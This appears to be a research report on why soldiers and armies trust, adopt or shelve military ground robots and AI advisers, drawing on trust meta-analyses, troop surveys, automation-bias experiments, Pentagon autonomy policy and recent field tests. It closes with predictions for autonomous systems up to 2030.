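Trusting a machine means being willing to rely on it when something is at stake. *How and why humans trust*, by Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, finds the same idea in research on trust between people, where many definitions share a willingness to be vulnerable as their core. A soldier needs this kind of trust to walk in front of a robot's gun, but not to watch the robot from behind a barrier.

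People can trust automation too much or too little. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse".

| | The machine is good enough for the task | The machine is not good enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldiers rely on it** | Appropriate use | Overreliance (misuse) |
| **Soldiers do not rely on it** | Disuse | Justified distrust |

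Trust is calibrated when people rely on a machine as much as its performance warrants. How reliable the machine needs to be depends on the task. In the invented example used earlier, soldiers would be right to send a robot to a bomb even if it worked only half the time, and to leave an equally unreliable pack robot behind when they went on patrol.

Disuse of automation and overreliance on it are both common, as *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) noted for the US Army Research Laboratory. Disuse can be just as deadly as overreliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favour of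 their own mistaken judgement.

### What makes people trust a robot?

The obvious explanation for distrust is that the robot works badly. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) tested this by pooling earlier research. It found 29 empirical papers, of which 10 had usable correlations and 11 had usable experiments.

| What might affect trust | Correlation with trust (*r*) | Effect in experiments (*d*) |
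|---|---|---|
| The robot, overall | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| The robot's performance, such as its failure rate | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| The robot's other attributes, such as its personality or closeness | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| The team, task and surroundings | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| The person | 0.09 | −0.02 |

A correlation of 0.34 means that differences in robot performance are associated with about 12 per cent of the variation in trust. The experimental measure, *d*, is the difference in average trust between two groups, in standard deviations. A *d* of 0.71 means that the average person who worked with the better robot would trust it more than about 76 per cent of those who worked with the worse robot would trust theirs.

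Performance has the highest figure in both columns, but the 0.71 rests on only two studies. The figure for the person also rests on two studies, one of which found almost no effect and the other a large negative one. Several of the pooled studies were about household or social robots, whose users had much less to lose than a soldier. Nearly all of the pooled studies measured trust only once, with a questionnaire, after people had used or watched the robot, and someone can report trusting a robot while staying ready to stop it.

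An update ten years later, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, drew on more research and found that characteristics of the robot, the person and the context all had significant effects on trust. So the effect of the person probably looked tiny in 2011 because few studies had examined it. Another review, *A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human–robot interaction*, concluded that designers should concentrate on improving performance where users are unsure how reliable the robot will be. Soldiers in a field trial are usually unsure of this.

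### Would you call in a drone?

The best known survey of American troops' trust in uncrewed machines was about aircraft. Between 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 service members who direct, or help direct, air strikes from the ground, and asked whether they would prefer a crewed aircraft or an armed drone in various situations. When the enemy was close and the risk of hitting friendly troops was high, almost 90 per cent preferred the crewed aircraft.

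*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) separates confidence, the belief that a drone can complete a mission, from trust, the willingness to use it for one. Respondents could have confidence in a drone without trusting it. Some described drone pilots as "coffee-drinking gamers" too far from the fighting to care about the troops below. The respondents wanted a pilot who shared some of their danger.

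The survey could not show that working with drones made people keener on them. On average, only 20 per cent of the strikes that respondents had controlled involved drones. Those with more drone experience were slightly keener on drones, but a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about 31 per cent of the time if experience made no difference. The share who preferred drones or had no preference was twice as high among those who had spoken more often with drone crews, but the equivalent figure there was 11 per cent, which also falls short of statistical significance. With so few experienced respondents, the survey could easily have missed a real effect.

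The findings annoyed people who worked with drones. Jon Askonas and Colby Howard replied in War on the Rocks that, in their experience, controllers who worked with drone pilots came to trust them. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) also predicted that troops would learn to trust drones. The most detailed reply, *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), came from a group that included senior drone pilots. They pointed to the battle for Sirte in Libya, where more than 70 per cent of strikes by Reaper drones were "danger close", meaning near enough to put friendly forces at significant risk. Some landed within 25 metres of friendly forces.

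They also criticised the sample. About half of the Marines qualified to control strikes served aboard crewed aircraft, and some other respondents were observers who were not certified to control strikes. According to an earlier article in War on the Rocks, the researchers recruited partly through veterans' groups and social media. The 90 per cent figure may therefore not hold for controllers in general.

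The strike records are good evidence that troops were willing to use drones, which is how Macdonald and Schneider define trust, but weaker evidence of what troops preferred. A Reaper's small missile could hit one man in an alley when a fighter's bomb would have killed the friendly troops beside him, so a controller might choose the drone while still preferring a pilot overhead. Attitudes may also have changed between the survey and the battle for Sirte in 2016.

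The drones in the survey had human pilots, so respondents were judging distant pilots, not software. For ground robots, the survey is therefore most useful as evidence about distance. The objection to distance applies much less to SWORDS, whose operator would have been a soldier at most a few hundred metres away.

### Officers, cadets and AI

Surveys about AI address autonomy more directly. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College asked senior officers at that college and the Naval War College to imagine a large war in which the Army adopted a new AI-enabled technology (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). He randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians it killed, and each officer rated nine versions. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how much each one changed trust.

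On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), officers' trust averaged 0.68 for technology that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous technology. They also trusted manually operated technology less than shared control, so they did not simply want as little autonomy as possible. Trust averaged 0.70 for technology with maximum precision and 0.59 for technology with moderate precision. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with the highest number lowering trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space made no meaningful difference.

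On average, the officers scored even full autonomy above 0.5, the neutral point, although Lushenko presents them as sceptical. Some were, including one who wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Of the average scores Lushenko discusses, only the one for the highest civilian deaths fell below neutral, at 0.47. The officers already knew how many civilians the technology would kill, so that score may reflect disapproval rather than distrust.

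*Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's shorter account for the Modern War Institute, explains that the results came from nearly 100 officers who do not represent the US military as a whole. He later put the same questions to almost 500 cadets in officer training at American universities. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept lower accuracy, especially if the technology contributed a lot to the mission.

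These officers and cadets said what they would trust, whereas Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured what people did with advice. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an identification that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

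People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people with a little knowledge are overconfident in AI, and that they learn its limits as they gain more. The differences are modest, though, and switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong.

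Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds and the civilians in 9 per cent. In rounds with wrong advice, the chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task.

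The cadets also took testing into account, as people with calibrated trust should. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing and training, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. This information made almost no difference to the civilians. The cadets' training may not explain the contrast, because they volunteered for the study and took part three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

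Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but that figure probably overstates disuse. The count behind it seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to reject. If each cadet saw five easier rounds and got AI advice in 44 per cent of them, there would be about 520 rounds with advice in total, almost exactly the 516 that the researchers counted.

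### Who had to trust the robot?

The soldiers who tried military robots often liked them. They usually had no power over whether the army kept the robots, whereas a cadet who distrusts an AI's advice can ignore it.

In the clearest case, SWORDS, there is little evidence that soldiers refused to use the robot. Hancock and colleagues repeat another paper's claim that it was never used in the field because soldiers did not trust it to work safely, but accounts from people closer to the project blame senior officers. The project's manager reported that soldiers wanted more of the robots. He had reason to want SWORDS to succeed, so soldiers may have had more doubts than he passed on.

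The Marines were fond of the LS3, but it still went into storage. Army officials dropped two versions of the MULE, probably before soldiers could have tried either. Officials' control over these decisions can also help a robot, as it did when Russia adopted the Uran-9 despite its poor trial in Syria.

Bomb-disposal teams had much more say, since the people who sent the robot forward would otherwise have had to approach the bomb themselves. Some became attached to their machines. Hancock and colleagues cite a 2007 *Washington Post* article about a unit that named its robot Sergeant Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts, the American medal for troops wounded or killed by an enemy. The medals suggest that the robot took some damage. The unit kept sending it out, which is better evidence of trust than the affection is. However, this is only one unit, and the newspaper may have covered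 it because it made a good story.

Operators and officials can disagree about a robot without either having misjudged it, because they stand to lose different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an armed robot at a guard post has a benefit of 10 to the soldier it replaces, a cost of 1, and a harm of 5 when it fails. By the formula used earlier, the soldier should want it if it succeeds more than 40 per cent of the time. An official who fears that one failure could discredit every armed robot might put the harm at 100, which raises the threshold to about 92 per cent. A robot that succeeded 80 per cent of the time would therefore be acceptable to the soldier but not to the official.

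Hancock and colleagues do report that users themselves rejected some robots. They knew of robots that units had never taken "out of the box", often because the robots had a bad reputation or looked complicated. SWORDS is the only example they name. Such cases would be easy to miss, since nobody has to announce that a robot has gone unused.

### Would one accident have stopped armed robots for 20 years?

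The Army's Kevin Fahey gave the clearest statement of why an official might hold back a robot that soldiers wanted. In 2008, he voiced the fear that one bad accident could keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years.

Nobody can test the forecast directly, because SWORDS had no such accident. Armed robots stayed out of regular American service even without one, though an accident might have kept them out longer. Neither the Army nor the Marine Corps had a programme of record for them almost a decade after the deployment to Iraq, and the Army halted the RCV 17 years after Fahey spoke.

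The Patriot air-defence system did have the sort of accident that Fahey feared. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootings partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment meant to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. People also made mistakes, and the organisation habitually defaulted to the automated settings. Much of this overreliance was built into how crews were expected to work, and did not come only from a few operators trusting the machine too much.

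The Army kept Patriot after the shootings, and two decades later Ukraine was using it to shoot down Russian missiles. Fahey made his forecast only five years after the shootings, but Patriot was already an example of an automated weapon that had killed friendly troops and stayed in service.

Patriot had advantages that SWORDS lacked. It was already part of the Army, with trained units and a budget, and troops under threat from ballistic missiles had few alternatives. The Army had three SWORDS robots in Iraq, doing a job that a soldier with a machine gun could do. An accident could easily have ended SWORDS, and perhaps other armed robots with it. So Fahey may have been right about a small, experimental programme. Patriot shows that an automated weapon can stay in service after fatal accidents, but a single case can't show how often that happens.

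### Bad machines or a hostile culture?

Soldiers' distrust of robots could be a sensible response to how the robots performed, or come from a military culture that values human courage and control. Distrust based on performance should fall when the robots improve or when their failures matter less, but distrust based on culture should persist.

Most of the evidence from ground robots fits the first explanation. Soldiers relied on the unarmed Talon in the same war as SWORDS, which they would have been less likely to do if they were hostile to robots in general. Lieutenant Colonel England, who had opposed sending SWORDS into combat, had a higher opinion of its improved successor, MAARS. Officials were also worried about real faults in SWORDS and the Uran-9.

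The survey of air-strike controllers is the best evidence that soldiers reject robots for cultural reasons. Some respondents knew drone pilots personally and still wanted someone in the cockpit. The officer who would never fully trust AI "no matter how good it is" had ruled out being persuaded by better performance, though that was one answer among nearly 100. Confidence in SWORDS also failed to return after the manufacturer's repairs, but this is not clear evidence of prejudice. The Army's tests had been too short to show whether the robot was reliable, so continued doubt was justified.

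Culture may still have raised the standard for armed robots above what safety required. To find out, an army would have to measure how often an armed robot endangers the wrong people, compare that with soldiers doing the same job, and see whether officers accepted the robot if it did better. No army seems to have published such a comparison. For the robots that armies shelved, poor or unproven performance is the better supported explanation of the distrust.

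There is much less evidence about overreliance on ground robots, partly because armies withdrew many of them before soldiers had time to grow complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more overreliance errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator has reason to watch a robot that keeps getting stuck, but may pay less attention after months with one that almost never fails. A two-week trial with engineers standing by is unlikely to reveal that change.

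## How far did doctrine, law and money decide the outcome?

A robot can work well and have its operators' trust but still leave a unit worse off. Soldiers have to drive, charge and repair it, and someone else has to watch for the enemy while the driver looks at a screen. An army's doctrine is its agreed account of what a system is for, who operates and supports it, and how units fight with it.

### What a robot costs a squad

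A US Army infantry squad has nine soldiers. If one of them steers a robot, he can't use his rifle or see much beyond his screen, so a second soldier has to guard him. That leaves seven soldiers to do the work of nine, so the robot must make each of them about 29 per cent more effective before the squad gains anything. A squad normally fights as two teams of four under a leader, with one team covering the other as it moves. A team that loses two soldiers may be too small to do either job, so the gain needed may be more than 29 per cent.

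The burden also depends on how long the robot needs a driver. Nine soldiers on a 12-hour patrol have 108 working hours in total. A pack robot that needs one soldier to steer it and another to guard it all the way takes 24 of those hours, whereas a small robot that looks into a tunnel for 20 minutes takes less than one. Soldiers could therefore tolerate steering a PackBot by hand, but Spot would have been a poor way to carry packs if they had to steer it the same way.

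Better software and controls could reduce the number of soldiers each robot needs. In 2023 Michael Cadieux, who directed the Army's research centre for ground vehicles, told DefenseScoop that the immediate question was whether one operator could control two robots. That would halve the number of soldiers per robot, though a squad with one driver and one guard would still be two soldiers short. Major General Curtis Buzzard, who ran the Army's centre for infantry and armour, was worried about the load on soldiers, because five different systems could mean five controllers, each with its own battery and training.

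The Ukrainian brigades that use the most robots have moved much of this work out of the infantry squad. Specialists steer the robots from further back, and workshops repair them. The robots still need a lot of human work, as do flying drones. CSIS counts three to six people for a single strike by a small drone. But robots can greatly reduce the time soldiers spend in danger. Delivering one robot's load to the front on foot would take ten soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each. If the walk takes four hours there and back, they spend a total of 40 hours in danger. If the robot needs three people for three hours, it takes nine hours of work, mostly in safer places, so it would be worth using even if half its trips failed.

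### Which comes first, the robots or the tactics?

Any new kind of robot can run into the circular problem that Foster-Miller's Robert Quinn complained of with SWORDS. The military needs robots to develop tactics for them, but it needs those tactics to justify buying the robots.

Lieutenant Colonel Matt England, who opposed sending SWORDS into combat, had already seen the Army overcome this problem with unarmed robots. He told AFCEA that as an infantryman he "couldn't imagine how a UGV would have any significance". In 2002 he helped introduce the first robots that searched caves in Afghanistan, and their success changed his mind. He began writing requirements for small robots with specific jobs. Later, in Iraq, only bomb-disposal teams had robots, and there were too few of them, so infantry units had to wait for a team or send soldiers to look at suspected bombs. England wrote a requirement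 for an infantry robot with an arm and a camera.

In both cases soldiers were already doing the job by hand, so the robot's purpose was clear without new tactics. It was harder to see what an armed robot was for. England believed the Army had a use for a small one, "but right now we don't know what that is".

A few robots at a training base are enough to start developing small-unit tactics, but not to work out how a brigade could supply itself by robot, which takes many operators, workshops and spare machines.

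Armies have sometimes dedicated a whole unit to experiments. The US Army's best known success was the 11th Air Assault Division (Test), formed at Fort Benning in 1963 to work out how infantry could fight from helicopters. Two years later the Army used the division's people and equipment to form the 1st Cavalry Division (Airmobile) and sent it to Vietnam, so many of the soldiers who had developed the tactics used them there. Britain had been less consistent with its Experimental Mechanized Force, which combined tanks, motorised infantry and artillery in 1927. The War Office broke it up after two summers of exercises and formed no permanent tank brigade until the 1930s.

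The US Army assigned a brigade at Fort Bliss, Texas, to test new equipment for Future Combat Systems. The brigade judged most of the first items poor, which was useful because it kept them out of other units. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory has more often borrowed ordinary units for its tests. The five infantrymen who operated the LS3 in Hawaii learned a good deal about it, but the Marines had no permanent unit to build on what they knew.

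Ukraine has learned mostly by using its systems. According to CSIS, its Delta battle management system began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas, and it gained applications one at a time as wartime needs arose. CSIS wants American units to train with autonomous systems from the start, so that tactics develop alongside the software.

### What the rules require of an armed robot

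Before soldiers handle a prototype in a US Army trial, the Army's test command issues a safety release, which describes the hazards and limits what the soldiers may do. The system needs further clearance before it goes to units. Under the Pentagon's safety standard, the more serious the remaining risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it. The decision to accept the risk of a rare gun fault can therefore fall to someone who gains little from the robot and would have to answer for an accident.

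Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that choose their own targets to undergo a further review besides the usual legal one. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The revision President Trump ordered in June 2026 was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but no new text seems to be public.

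The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human "in the loop", a phrase that never appears in Pentagon policy, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains. In June 2026, a Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS that the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

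What a robot needs depends mainly on whether it is armed and who picks the targets.

| Robot | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed carrier, such as the LS3 or S-MET | No | No |
| Armed robot whose operator selects every target, as on the RCV | Yes | No |
| Robot that selects incoming drones to defend a staffed base, while an operator can stop it | Yes | No, because the directive exempts this use |
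| Robot that selects people as targets and fires on them | Yes | Yes, before formal development and again before fielding |

Three senior officials have to agree each time. Before fielding, they check that tests were realistic and allowed for enemy interference, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves unexpectedly. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get instructions from the operator. A robot that has lost its control link can't reach the operator, so in that case it would have to stop.

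The officials must also verify that adequate training, tactics and doctrine exist and that operators and commanders use them. This rule need not recreate the circular problem, because the directive defines fielding as operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". Soldiers can therefore develop tactics with a robot before the officials approve it for fielding.

The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress whenever it waives the senior review for urgent military need, according to the Congressional Research Service. Senator Ruben Gallego has warned that if the Pentagon revises its autonomous weapons policy hastily, accidents could harm civilians or friendly troops, and allies might then restrict American use of their bases (DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026)).

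No ground robot is known to have been rejected because of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09*. It was first issued in 2012, five years after SWORDS reached Iraq and more than a year after the Army cancelled the armed MULE. That version excluded unarmed platforms, so it did not cover the LS3. The directive covered the RCV, but the RCV's operators were supposed to choose the targets, and the officials who objected to it cited its price.

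In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet required the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Since the 2023 revision, officials have refused to discuss individual systems, so a later decision to reject a weapon could have stayed secret. The revision probably made approval easier to seek. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it added no major new limits and turned a vague process into a clear procedure.

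The directive could still have discouraged proposals without leaving a trace. A project manager who wrongly thinks it bans autonomous weapons, or who wants to avoid two rounds of senior approval, may never propose one. There is no public example of this with a ground robot. Safety rules did change SWORDS, but commanders kept it behind sandbags even after it had passed certification.

### Money, careers or an outside threat?

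Political scientists have long disagreed about why armies adopt some new ways of fighting and resist others. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, who later worked on the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon, argued that the spread of an innovation depends on how much it costs and how far an organisation has to change to use it. He called this "adoption capacity" theory. A navy that buys an aircraft carrier, for example, still has to learn to operate aircraft from it and to build a fleet around it.

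For ground robots, the theory predicts that armies will readily keep cheap ones that fit into existing units and struggle with expensive ones that require new units. This prediction fits most of the cases well. Bomb-disposal teams could add a robot without reorganising, whereas the RCV cost almost $3 million and needed control vehicles with their own crews. Russia could afford the Uran-9 but did not develop a way of fighting with it, and the robot has hardly appeared in the war in Ukraine, which should have suited it. Horowitz also expected younger organisations to change more easily, and Ukraine formed its 3rd Assault Brigade only after the 2022 invasion.

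The theory is weaker on timing, because a military that can adopt a technology may still have no reason to. Ukraine could have afforded simple supply robots in 2022 but did not use them in large numbers until 2025. The United States could have afforded 80 SWORDS robots many times over.

In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Peter Rosen argued that a military changes in peacetime when respected senior officers develop a new theory of how to win and create a path to promotion for younger officers who practise it. This can take a generation, because the younger officers must first rise to command. If Rosen is right, robots whose operators have no such path are likely to remain experiments.

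Bomb-disposal technicians already had a profession, and their robots lasted. The soldiers who tried the LS3, SWORDS and the RCV were mostly infantry or cavalry with other careers to return to. The S-MET is a counterexample, since the Army bought hundreds of these carriers without creating a career around them. Rosen might answer that the S-MET changed how soldiers carry equipment, not how they fight. Ukraine is a harder case. The 3rd Assault Brigade now has specialised robot units and a school, but it formed its specialised attack unit after more than a year of using robots. The new careers there seem to have followed the robots' success, though they may help to preserve it. Rosen treated wartime innovation separately and doubted that it would often come quickly enough to affect the war.

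In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen expected most pressure for change to come from outside the military. In his account, military organisations tend to keep to familiar routines until a defeat or a growing threat leads civilian leaders to intervene, often with help from a dissenting officer. One of his main examples is Britain in the 1930s, where ministers pressed for fighter defences while much of the air force's leadership preferred bombers.

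Threat fits the record of ground robots better than the other factors in these theories. The US military acquired thousands when roadside bombs were killing its soldiers, and both Russia and Ukraine turned to simple robots when drones made supply routes deadly. Civilian intervention fits less well, because in Ukraine a battalion commander started the 3rd Assault Brigade's programme, and the government's large orders and points system came later.

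Civilian pressure has achieved little without an urgent threat. In 2000 the US Congress set a legal goal of making one-third of operational ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015. In 2015 the Army had no armed ground robots in regular service.

The helicopter division shows that the theories can be hard to separate. In 1962, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered the Army to reexamine air mobility, which supports Posen's theory. But Army aviators had helped draft the order, and senior officers had promoted the idea for years, so Rosen counts the division as a change from within.

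The Pentagon is now trying several of these remedies at once. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to create a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own part of the planned command. The Pentagon's autonomous warfare group started with $225 million in late 2025, and the department then requested roughly $54 billion for the group's 2027 budget.

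The most interesting item for Rosen's theory, the creation of career fields for robotics, costs much less. A memo obtained by Vincent set 4 December 2026 as the date for directing the services on these fields. The command's civilian sponsors are imposing the careers from above, whereas Rosen expected respected officers to create them. If the services set up the new jobs but rarely promote the people in them, he would expect the effort to fade when its sponsors leave.

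### Would a budget line have saved them?

A simpler possibility than any of these theories is that armies drop robots that have no budget line, powerful sponsor or urgent need behind them, whatever soldiers find in trials. SWORDS fits this well, since the brigade in Iraq reportedly wanted 20 more but the responsible office never asked for the money. The LS3 met DARPA's main goal, but no service was willing to pay for the next stage.

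However, the Army halted the RCV even though it had years of planned funding and reportedly a chosen builder. Gladiator was also dropped, despite development money and a contract for prototypes. Crewed vehicles have been cancelled after heavy investment too. The Army spent more than $1 billion on the M10 Booker, a light tank that had gone through operational testing and entered early production before it was cancelled in 2025. *The Modernization Dilemma* (Blakesleay, Brittingham and Heath, 2026) compares the Booker with a cancelled infantry vehicle and a cancelled scout helicopter. It concludes that the Army ended all three because its expectations of future combat had changed and the designs could not meet them. The paper covers only cancelled programmes, so it can't show whether those that survived had faced less change.

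Robots bought to meet an urgent need have a better record of staying in use. Many of the small robots in Iraq and Afghanistan began as emergency purchases outside the regular budget, and units kept using them for years. SWORDS also began with an urgent request, but the need was not urgent, because soldiers could guard a base without it.

The trials of the leftover Future Combat Systems equipment are the best evidence that test results can matter too. The SUGV scouting robot and the ground sensors had the same programme and sponsor, and were tried by the same soldiers. Money and sponsorship therefore can't easily explain why the Pentagon's testers recommended only the SUGV, or why the Army later cancelled several of the others. But soldiers already knew what a small scouting robot was good for, so the SUGV may have had an advantage before the trials began.

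Trials can also affect whether a robot gets a sponsor. The Marine Corps might have asked for money for the LS3 if it had been quiet enough to take on patrol, so what the Marines found in Hawaii was probably part of the reason the robot had no budget line.

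## What do these cases predict for military use of autonomous AI?

Most of the robots in these cases had little autonomy. Whether armies kept them depended less on their software than on the consequences of a failure and how badly soldiers needed the machine. If the same holds for autonomous systems, these factors should help predict which ones armies will adopt. The table gives five predictions for the years to 2030. They are based on about ten cases, most of them American, so each includes an observation that would count against it.

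| Prediction | Reason | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous ground robots will carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and scout in large numbers before they attack in large numbers | A failed delivery usually costs a vehicle and its load, but a failed attack can kill the wrong people | An army gives ordinary units more ground robots that attack than robots that carry or scout |
| Armies will buy cheap robots in quantity before expensive ones | Commanders can afford to lose them | An army fields hundreds of robots at over $1 million each while it has few cheap ones |
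| Armies at war will adopt robots faster than armies at peace | War can make it deadly to do without them | An army at peace goes from a first request to thousands of robots in under two years |
| One frightening failure near friendly troops will stop a system more often than a low success rate will | Officers confined SWORDS over movements nobody had ordered, while Ukraine keeps robots that often fail to arrive | Armies carry on after such failures but regularly drop systems for failing often |
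| AI that only advises people will spread faster than robots | It needs no driver, spare parts or place in a squad | Units leave such tools unused, or armies withdraw them as often as they shelve robots |

The first prediction would be wrong for aircraft. Ukraine sent a million drones to the front in 2024, according to a Ukrainian minister cited by Reuters, and many of the country's drones are small attack models that destroy themselves on impact. So armies don't avoid a machine simply because it kills. An attack drone flies away from its own side and has to work only once, whereas a ground robot with a machine gun drives among its own infantry and has to come back.

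### Scouting and carrying before shooting

The most ambitious recent test took place at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026. DARPA used four vehicles from RACER, its programme for autonomous off-road driving. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes how one vehicle, guided by satellite images, climbed a hill while the other three waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped. Two others moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike then hit a target about 300 yards away.

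The vehicles drove and searched by themselves, but a person controlled the weapons. Jason Gregory, one of the programme's managers, said the vehicles would not fire until a human gave the order, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (商傳媒, 2026). The lead vehicle also carried a small drone that could inspect a target or take a munition to it.

The reports differ on who wanted the test. Campbell and Slayton name US European Command, which was interested in sending autonomous vehicles ahead of American troops. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* names European allies. The first is more likely, because Gregory spoke of how a unit might use the vehicles in that command's area. DARPA has not announced a purchase. It planned further tests in December to get soldiers' opinions, and suggested that such vehicles could also carry food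 and ammunition or evacuate the wounded.

One operator supervised all four vehicles at Fort Knox, whereas four RCV prototypes in the Army's July 2024 exercise had needed three control vehicles and their crews. That is a big improvement if it lasts, but the Fort Knox test was a proof of concept on a prepared range. DARPA does not seem to have published how many runs it made, how often the software raised a false alarm or how often a person had to step in. The test fits the prediction because the autonomy was used for moving and looking, but it is weak support because the whole scenario led up to an attack.

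Project Convergence, the US Army's series of large exercises for trying new equipment together, also included robots that attacked. In the scenario for its fifth edition, in March and April 2025, an enemy had captured Fort Irwin in California, and robotic vehicles led the ground assault to retake it once the enemy's defences were down. *Army's latest networked-warfare experiment 'took back' Fort Irwin* (Defense One, 2025) points out that the Army did not have such vehicles yet. Lieutenant General David Hodne said afterwards that the Army kept finding new uses for robots and had to work out which gave the best return. On 1 May, the Army halted the RCV, the robot closest to the ones in the scenario.

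A less aggressive job at the same exercise was breaching, or opening a path through obstacles such as mines and wire. Overland AI (2025), which makes self-driving software, announced that it had successfully demonstrated an autonomous breaching vehicle with an Army engineer brigade, using its software on an S-MET, the wheeled carrier the Army already owned. This is the company's own account, and it did not announce any order.

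The sixth edition, in July 2026, was the largest so far. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports that nearly 10,000 troops from five countries tried more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations against a regiment that was free to fight back. The regiment jammed signals. The temperature reached 50.5 degrees Celsius, and lithium-ion batteries in drones and robots performed poorly in the heat. One drone malfunctioned in an early test. The Army said the results would help it decide what to develop or buy.

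British troops there used eight GEREON ground robots made by ARX Robotics. The robots scouted, detected drones, carried electronic warfare equipment, delivered supplies and evacuated casualties, and the company says they completed every scenario, according to Army Technology. The listed tasks did not include attacking, and the trial involved little autonomy, since the article describes it as a demonstration of "remote operation". L3Harris (2026), which mounted a drone detector on one of the robots, also called it "remotely controlled". The company's claim does not cover how often soldiers had to change a battery or rescue a stuck robot.

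Two GEREONs then joined Britain's 4 Brigade in Kenya for Exercise Haraka Storm. West (2026) reports in *ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network* that, according to ARX, the robots identified targets and sent them to ASGARD, the British Army's AI-enabled targeting network. ARX says this made it ten times faster to find a target, decide what to do and act. One battalion also used a robot as a sentry on a supply route.

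The tenfold figure is hard to judge without the starting time. A lorry travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 5 kilometres in ten minutes but only 500 metres in one, so a cut from ten minutes to one could decide whether a strike hits it. A cut from ten hours to one would also be tenfold, but it wouldn't help against that lorry. No purchase followed directly from the exercise, but the British Army had already given ARX a first contract, for GEREONs with surveillance equipment. This fits the prediction that an army at peace would buy the scouting version first.

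The US Army is still interested in armed ground robots. In November 2026 it held a live-fire demonstration in Germany that combined drone strikes, armed ground vehicles and existing missiles to evaluate options for future units (Singsit, 2026, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*). This goes against the pattern, but SWORDS, MAARS and the RCV also fired their guns in trials and never reached ordinary units. The Army would have to buy such vehicles in quantity to refute the prediction.

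So far the Army is closer to buying supply robots. In an April 2026 request, it called the last stretch to the front the "most dangerous and logistically complex" part of the battlefield (DefenseScoop, 2026). In August it picked six companies, and a unit will test their robots in an operational assessment in early 2027. The soldiers' feedback will inform the production decision (John, 2026, in *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*).

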